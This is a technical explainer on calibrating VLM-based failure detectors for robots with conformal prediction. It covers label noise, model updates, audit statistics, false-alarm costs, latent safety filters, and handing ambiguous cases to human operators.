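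Labelling errors do much less damage if they are unrelated to the scores. Mislabelled failures then score like other failures, and the true miss rate stays within 10% as long as mislabelled successes tend to score lower than real failures. But two VLMs shown the same hidden gap are likely to make related mistakes. A β of 0.3 isn't pessimistic, since Gemma-4-31B-it missed 27% of REFLECT's 30 failures and Gemini 3 Flash missed 60%.

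### Why results on noisy labels can mislead

The guarantee can still hold when some calibration labels are wrong. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier with labels from one annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of the images. With a 90% target, the prediction sets included the majority's label about 93% of the time. The classifier usually assigns wrong labels a low probability, so calibrating with them makes the prediction sets larger.

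This result concerns ten classes with a guarantee pooled across them. An alarm for rare failures is closer to another test by Einbinder and colleagues, in which coverage fell when they relabelled cases of the rarest class as the most common one. They compare this to annotators marking rare abnormal medical cases as normal. Labelling a failed attempt "success" is the same kind of error.

Corrections for noisy labels exist, but they require information about the noise. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) estimates the correct threshold by subtracting the contribution of random labels, which requires the noise rate and a simple model of how errors arise. VLM errors that cluster on hard clips don't fit such a model. Einbinder and colleagues also describe a general correction that amounts to lowering α by the amount of noise, which is impossible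 when α is 10% and the noise is 30%. Human labels can also be biased, and *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) warns that conformal prediction can't correct a systematic bias in them.

A better repair is to have a person check some of the labels, including some of the labelled successes. Checking only the labelled failures would remove the 40 false ones but miss the 60 true failures labelled as successes. In the example, a person could check all 180 labelled failures and a random quarter of the 820 labelled successes. These 385 checks would find 140 true failures among the labelled failures and about 15 among the labelled successes. Each of those 15 represents four failures, so it gets a weight of 4 in the weighted threshold rule. The team knows the density ratio exactly because it chose the sampling rate. With a 10% limit, at most four of the 15 can fall below the threshold, and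 the bound again applies to true failures.

It may also be possible to identify which machine labels to trust. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) uses checked examples that the model mislabelled to keep the error rate among accepted labels near a target. With 10 such examples, the error rate stayed close to or below the target but varied a lot between runs. It varied much less with 50, and only slightly less again with 100. The method suits training data better than calibration data, because the accepted failures will tend to be the easy ones.

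### New models, new prompts and reused data

A provider can update a model without changing its name. Suppose an update lowers the model's log-odds of failure by 1 for every video. With a threshold of 0.30, any failure that used to score between 0.30 and 0.54 now goes unnoticed, although the model still ranks the videos in the same order. Changing the prompt, frame rate or image size can have the same effect.

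If the team has kept its calibration recordings, it can repair the guarantee with little work by running the new model on them and computing a new threshold. It doesn't need to collect new failures, provided that neither the provider nor the team used those recordings to train or choose the new version.

Choosing a prompt on the calibration set makes a bad threshold more likely. With 30 failures and a 10% limit on the miss rate, a threshold has a 15% chance of a true miss rate above 15%. If an engineer tries five equally good prompts whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one threshold is that bad is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Keeping the prompt with the fewest false alarms favours thresholds that are too high. Real prompts make related errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but in the same direction.

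The simplest solution is to divide the failures into three groups before starting: one for choosing the prompt, one for setting the threshold and one for the final audit. A team with too few failures to split can instead correct for choosing among five prompts by dividing the 5% risk of a bad threshold by five, to 1%. With the threshold at the lowest failure score, a 10% limit then requires 44 failures instead of 29.

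### Checks to run while the robot is in use

An operator can detect an unannounced model update by scoring the same 50 or so recordings every day with the same settings and comparing the results with the original scores. This check needs no labels. Because the recordings never change, any difference beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the model or the software around it.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can show whether the scores of all recent attempts differ from those at calibration time, but it is a weak check on missed failures. If 5% of attempts fail, even a complete change in the failures' scores can move the overall distribution by at most five percentage points. A difference that size needs roughly 1,500 old and 1,500 recent attempts to reach the usual 5% significance level. The test can also react to harmless changes, such as failures becoming rarer.

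The most direct check is an audit that collects failures that weren't used in calibration, has a person confirm them, and counts how many the alarm missed. For each audit size, the table shows how many misses would be surprising (less than a 5% chance) if the true miss rate were 10%, and how often the audit would detect a higher rate.

| Audited failures | Misses needed to reject a 10% rate | Chance of noticing a 20% rate | Chance of noticing a 30% rate |
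|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 12% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 37% | 76% |
| 30 | 7 | 39% | 84% |
| 50 | 10 | 56% | 96% |
| 100 | 16 | 87% | over 99% |

An audit of 30 failures will usually detect a tripling of the miss rate, but more often than not it will fail to detect a doubling. Passing the audit is also weak evidence that the limit holds, because three misses in 30 are exactly 10% but are compatible with a true rate of up to 24%.

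The sample must include failures that raised no alarm, and these are slow to find. If 50 of 1,000 attempts fail and the alarm misses five of them, a reviewer has to watch around 190 attempts that raised no alarm to find each missed failure, assuming no false alarms.

A team that repeats an ordinary test every week will eventually get a false warning by chance. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, where they test whether a learned safety function still fits a robot's behaviour. They multiply together the payoffs from a series of small bets against the hypothesis that it does. If that hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however often someone checks it.

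The same idea works for an audit. The auditor keeps a running product that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.9 for every missed failure and by 0.9 for every caught one. If the product reaches 20, that is a warning to stop trusting the threshold. When the true miss rate is at most 10%, each step multiplies the product by at most 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. A warning typically takes about 25 audited failures if the true miss rate is 30%, and about 70 if it is 20%.

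When an audit fails, the team can lower the threshold at once and then look for the cause. If the model now scores the fixed recordings differently, the model has changed. If the scores are the same, a person should next recheck a sample of the calibration labels, including the "successes". If those labels are right, either the robot's failures have changed or the original calibration set was unrepresentative by chance. In both cases the team needs to recalibrate with recent failures. It can use the failures from the audit if it collects new ones for the next audit.

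## What a low miss rate costs in false alarms

Luo and colleagues showed in a test with noise that even a random failure score can meet a limit on missed failures. Under a 10% limit, though, such a score also flags about 90% of successes as failures.

A score that better separates failures from successes lowers that false-alarm rate. The table shows by how much in an idealised case where failure scores and success scores follow bell curves of equal width. Moving the curves further apart raises the ranking quality (AUROC).

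| AUROC | False alarms at a 10% miss rate | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.76 | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| 0.92 | 24% | 36% | 63% |
| 0.98 | 4% | 9% | 25% |

Foresight's AUROC on long household tasks was 0.76. On these curves, even a score with an AUROC of 0.92 would flag almost two thirds of successes if it could miss at most 1% of failures. Real scores won't follow the curves exactly.

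Real VLM scores can come close to the random row, as the token probabilities did in the driving monitor that Marques and colleagues built.

### How many alarms are real

With a better score, the same driving monitor caught 89.6% of unsafe frames at a false-alarm rate of 51.8%. The test data had 2,489 unsafe frames and 12,832 safe ones, so about one alarm in four was real (about 2,230 true alarms and 6,650 false ones).

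That share depends heavily on how common failures are. If a share π of cases are failures, *d* is the share of failures caught and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

The table keeps *d* at 89.6% and varies the other two.

| Cases that are failures | *f* = 51.8% | *f* = 10% | *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 25% | 63% | 94% |
| 5% | 8% | 32% | 83% |
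| 1% | 1.7% | 8% | 48% |

The simulated drives involved hard braking, pedestrians on the road and walls, so danger was far more frequent, at 16%, than in normal driving. If that frequency were 1%, fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real. An alarm from this monitor multiplies the odds of danger by only 0.896/0.518, or 1.7, so odds of 1 to 99 would rise to about 1.7 to 99. For half the alarms to be real at that frequency, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9%.

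General VLMs also raise many false alarms in ordinary driving. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tested whether models watching a video stream warn of danger at the right moment. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 38.9 false warnings per uneventful driving clip and 14.0 per uneventful clip of daily life. Models that gave more useful first warnings also tended to raise more false alarms (correlation 0.64), and none combined high recall with few false alarms. Stronger models have appeared since.

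### When safe and unsafe cases look alike

Some false alarms are unavoidable because a filter can't distinguish certain safe cases from unsafe ones. In November 2026, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* introduced a way to count these false alarms for latent safety filters, which judge actions from a compressed representation.

If a safe and an unsafe situation have exactly the same representation, any filter that uses that representation gives both the same decision for the same action. Exact matches almost never occur in real data, so the paper sorts past actions into cells, each containing similar representations and similar actions. The **overlap** is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one unsafe action.

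The theorem applies to filters that make one decision per cell. If such a filter accepts none of the unsafe actions in the data, it refuses a share of the safe actions at least as large as the overlap.

The proof is a count. Let cell *j* contain *a*ⱼ safe actions and *b*ⱼ unsafe ones. To accept no unsafe action, the filter must refuse every cell where *b*ⱼ is at least 1, along with all the safe actions in it. The share of safe actions refused is therefore at least

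overlap = (sum of *a*ⱼ over cells with *b*ⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of *a*ⱼ over all cells)

A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum, so no higher bound is possible.

Suppose three cells contain 50, 30 and 20 safe actions, and 0, 1 and 9 unsafe ones. The overlap is (30 + 20)/100 = 50%, because the second and third cells contain both kinds of action. To catch the single unsafe action in the second cell, a filter must also refuse the 30 safe ones there. A filter allowed to miss one unsafe action in ten could accept that cell and refuse only 20% of safe actions.

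### Three filters at one conformal level

The paper then compared three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. Each maze has one extra block at a random position, which only the camera reveals. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. The designs use the safety labels in different places:

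- **Planner's representation:** a world model learns to predict what happens next without safety labels, and a classifier on top of its representation learns from the labels.
- **Joint training:** the labels also help train the world model itself.
- **Separate encoder:** a second network learns its own representation from the labels alone, and the world model stays unchanged.

All three use the same kind of classifier and a conformal limit of 2% on accepted unsafe actions. The researchers took one unsafe action from each of 598 calibration episodes to avoid counting similar moments from the same episode repeatedly.

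| | Planner's representation | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Accepted, of those unsafe only because of the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached with the filter on | 39% | 32% | 72% |

With no filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but many episodes ended in a collision. The separate encoder prevented most collisions without reducing the share of goals reached, although 6% of its episodes still ended against a wall, more than with either of the other two filters.

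All three filters have about the same miss rate, so the miss rate doesn't show that the first two barely detect the block. One test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's representation never told the two scenes apart, while the separate encoder's filter was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs.

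A weak representation adds more false alarms as the limit on the miss rate gets stricter. At a 0.2% limit, the filters reject 67%, 64% and 28% of safe actions, in the order of the table. At a 20% limit, all three reject about 4%.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. Dividing the separate encoder's representation into 200 groups instead of 100 lowers its overlap to 37%. The overlap also doesn't limit how well a trained classifier can perform, because the classifier can separate actions within a cell. This is one reason the third filter refuses only 16% of safe actions. The overlap correctly identified the best design, but the first two designs are too close to rank. All the results come from one maze and one world model.

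### When the camera does not show contact

A better encoder can recover details that another encoder discarded, but not details the camera never recorded. This limit matters for VLMs that judge assembly, the hardest task in the benchmark by Navasardyan and colleagues.

Suppose the gripper blocks the view so that 30% of failures look exactly like 40% of successes, and the VLM catches every other failure. To miss at most 10% of failures, it must flag at least two thirds of the look-alike failures. It will then flag the same share of look-alike successes, or about 27% of all successes. An ordinary threshold treats identical scores the same way, so it would flag the full 40%. A larger model or a better prompt can't improve this tradeoff without other evidence, such as a second camera or a force sensor.

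*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* measured false alarms in a pouring test on a real robot arm. The arm held an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty, and a monitor stopped any pour that it predicted would spill. The researchers set the thresholds from 50 recorded spills, with a target miss rate of 12%. With a full bottle, the robot spilled in 14% of 50 trials when the monitor used only a camera, and also in 14% when it used a camera and a touch sensor on the finger. But the camera-only monitor stopped 82% of harmless pours from an empty bottle, compared with 40% with touch. It also stopped 86% of pours from a full bottle, so it barely distinguished full bottles from empty ones.

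VLMs have the same difficulty with hidden properties. In *TouchBench*, Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) filmed people handling objects with a pressure-sensing glove and asked four VLMs to compare pairs of clips, for example to judge which bottle holds more liquid. The models' average accuracy was 66.4% when the property was visible and 49.8% when it was not (guessing gives 50%). Adding the glove's readings to the prompt as text raised accuracy on the hidden properties to 62.9%.

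Models can sometimes infer "hidden" information from video, though. After training on the task, one model reached 67.4% from video alone, perhaps by learning indirect visual cues. Adding the glove readings to the training brought it to 73.1%. These clips show human hands, so the numbers don't apply to robots, but the results are a good reason to give a VLM force or touch readings before lowering its threshold.

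### AnySafe: the threshold as a distance

In some systems, a stricter limit on missed failures leaves the robot less physical space to use. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user show the robot a picture of an outcome to avoid, such as objects lying in one corner of a table. Its filter measures how similar the current scene is to the picture and treats every scene above a similarity threshold as a failure.

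The threshold is set using pairs of images that count as showing the same failure, so that on average at most a fraction α of these pairs fall outside the failure region. Lowering α enlarges the region. On a real robot arm sweeping objects across a table, both α = 0.1 and α = 0.01 kept the objects out of the forbidden area, but with α = 0.01 intervention came earlier and left a wider margin.

The user can also change the size of the region by changing what counts as the same failure. In tests with a simulated car, the researchers labelled two positions as the same if they were within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres of each other. The car's closest approach to the forbidden position then averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. It makes sense to use the labels to express how much distance the user wants, and α only to allow for errors in the similarity measure.

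The guarantee covers only the similarity measure. With α = 0.005 and the 0.5-metre labels, the filter's fallback controller kept the car out of the failure region in 92.4% of runs that started where avoiding it was possible. The car entered the region in the other 7.6%, far above α (0.5%), because the controller and the learned prediction of future danger also make errors.

### RESCUE: whether an alarm is worth acting on

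The value of an alarm also depends on what the robot does next. *RESCUE*, from October 2026, works this out for a robot that stops and starts again at every alarm. A true alarm saves the time the robot would have spent on a doomed attempt. A false alarm costs a reset and a new attempt, which may itself fail. The two balance when the false-alarm rate equals

*f*\* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *d* × (saving per caught failure) / (cost per false alarm),

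where *p* is the share of attempts that fail. Below *f*\*, acting on the alarms is cheaper than ignoring them.

One monitor in the study raised an alarm when the arm had hardly moved for a while. On a simulated set of tasks, the policy OpenVLA-OFT failed 13.7% of the time, and the monitor caught 87.9% of the failures. On average it caught them at step 133 of 220, which saved time worth 0.09 resets. A false alarm cost 1.24 resets. The break-even rate is therefore

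0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 = 1.0%

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so using it was worse than never intervening. With this policy, even a detector that flagged every failure at the first step would be better than never intervening only if its false-alarm rate were below about 3%.

This result was typical. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, the usual measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts, but using a monitor was not shown to be cheaper than never intervening in any of the 15. On a deliberately weakened policy that failed more often, one type of monitor saved money in three of six tests.

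The failures in *RESCUE* were mild, because each was a simulated robot running out of time. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the break-even rate above would rise to about 11%, and the same monitor would be worth using. The study is therefore a strong argument against resetting a robot over harmless failures, but it provides little evidence about dangerous ones.

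Replacing the reset with a gentler scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses and backs off before continuing, also cut the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13. The researchers then restored 66 failed attempts at many points and tried both continuing and running the recovery script. For 32 of them, neither response reached an estimated success rate of 50% from any point, so even an early alarm would not have made either one likely to succeed.

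### Choosing α from the costs

If the failure score is a calibrated probability, the costs of the two errors set the threshold directly, and there is no need to choose α. For an uncalibrated score, a team can compare the expected cost per case at several values of α:

cost(α) = π × *C*_miss × α + (1 − π) × *C*_false × *f*(α)

Here *f*(α) is the false-alarm rate at that limit, and *C*_miss should count only the harm that an alarm could have prevented. Lowering α is worthwhile as long as

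(rise in *f*) / (fall in α) < π*C*_miss / ((1 − π)*C*_false)

Suppose that accepting an unsafe action is 20 times as bad as refusing a safe one (an invented ratio). The table uses the maze results to give the separate encoder's weighted error total per 1,000 actions, counting each needless refusal as 1 and each accepted unsafe action as 20. In the maze data, 16.8% of actions were unsafe. The last column assumes that only 1% are unsafe and that the filter otherwise behaves the same.

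| Limit α | Safe actions refused | Cost if 16.8% are unsafe | Cost if 1% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 28.0% | 240 | 278 |
| 1% | 20.5% | 204 | 205 |
| 2% | 16.1% | 201 | 163 |
| 5% | 11.4% | 263 | 123 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 396 | 91 |
| 20% | 4.4% | 709 | 84 |
| No filter | 0% | 3,360 | 200 |

The best limit is 2% when unsafe actions are common and about 20% when they are rare. When they are rare, a 1% limit has a slightly higher cost than using no filter. A better representation can lower the cost more than tuning α. When 16.8% of actions are unsafe, the filter that uses the planner's representation has a cost of at least 318 at any of these limits.

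The team should choose α before looking at the calibration failures. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the standard guarantee doesn't hold when α is chosen from the observed data, and uses a different statistic, the e-value, which allows α to be chosen that way. It is simpler to estimate *f*(α) on the data used for choosing the prompt, fix α, and then set the threshold on fresh failures.

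### Handing ambiguous cases to a person

When a prediction set contains both "success" and "failure", it makes sense to involve a person. Similarly, the robot in Yuan and colleagues' work asks a clarifying question when several motions remain possible. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Failure Detection in Robotic Manipulation* (Chowdhury and Au, 2026) proposes a related arrangement in which a VLM judges whether it can complete a task and, if not, pauses and hands over to a human operator.

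Whether this is practical depends on how many cases are ambiguous. In the driving monitor's test with Qwen, 37.6% of frames got both labels. At one judgment per second, a person would have to answer about 1,350 questions an hour. Grouping neighbouring frames would reduce that number, since they would often lead to the same question, but a person still couldn't keep up for long.

Reviewers' mistakes also add to the miss rate. If half of all failures end up in ambiguous sets and the reviewer overlooks a tenth of those, the limit on the miss rate rises from 10% to 15%.

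*A Human-in-the-Loop Confidence-Aware Failure Recovery Framework for Modular Robot Policies* (Banerjee, Palempalli and colleagues, 2026) weighs the burden of answering questions against the consequences of failure for a robot that picks up food for people who can't feed themselves. Several components could be at fault, such as the one that recognises the food or the one that chooses how to pick it up. The robot asks about a component only if the expected gain in confidence outweighs the estimated effort of answering.

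Ten participants, wearing resistance bands to simulate limited mobility, compared a robot that asked selectively with one that always asked and one that never did. They found selective asking significantly less mentally and physically demanding than constant asking, and rated it as more successful than never asking. Two people with real mobility limitations, who tried the robots at home, gave ratings in the same direction. One of them added that waiting while the robot failed and tried again was also frustrating, so asking too little also burdens the user.

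These sessions measured workload over only a few plates of food, so they can't show whether people would begin to ignore a robot that asks too often. Hospital staff call this problem alarm fatigue. There is reason to expect it with robots too, because if 1.7% of alarms are real, an operator who ignores every alarm is right 98% of the time.

A strict limit on missed failures can backfire if operators ignore alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 89.6% of failures, but the operator responds to only half of its alarms. The operator would then stop about 45% of failures. With a less sensitive monitor that catches 70% of failures but raises fewer alarms, an operator who responds to 95% of them would stop about two thirds. These response rates are invented, but a team can measure its own by logging how many alarms, including a few staged ones, people act on in time.
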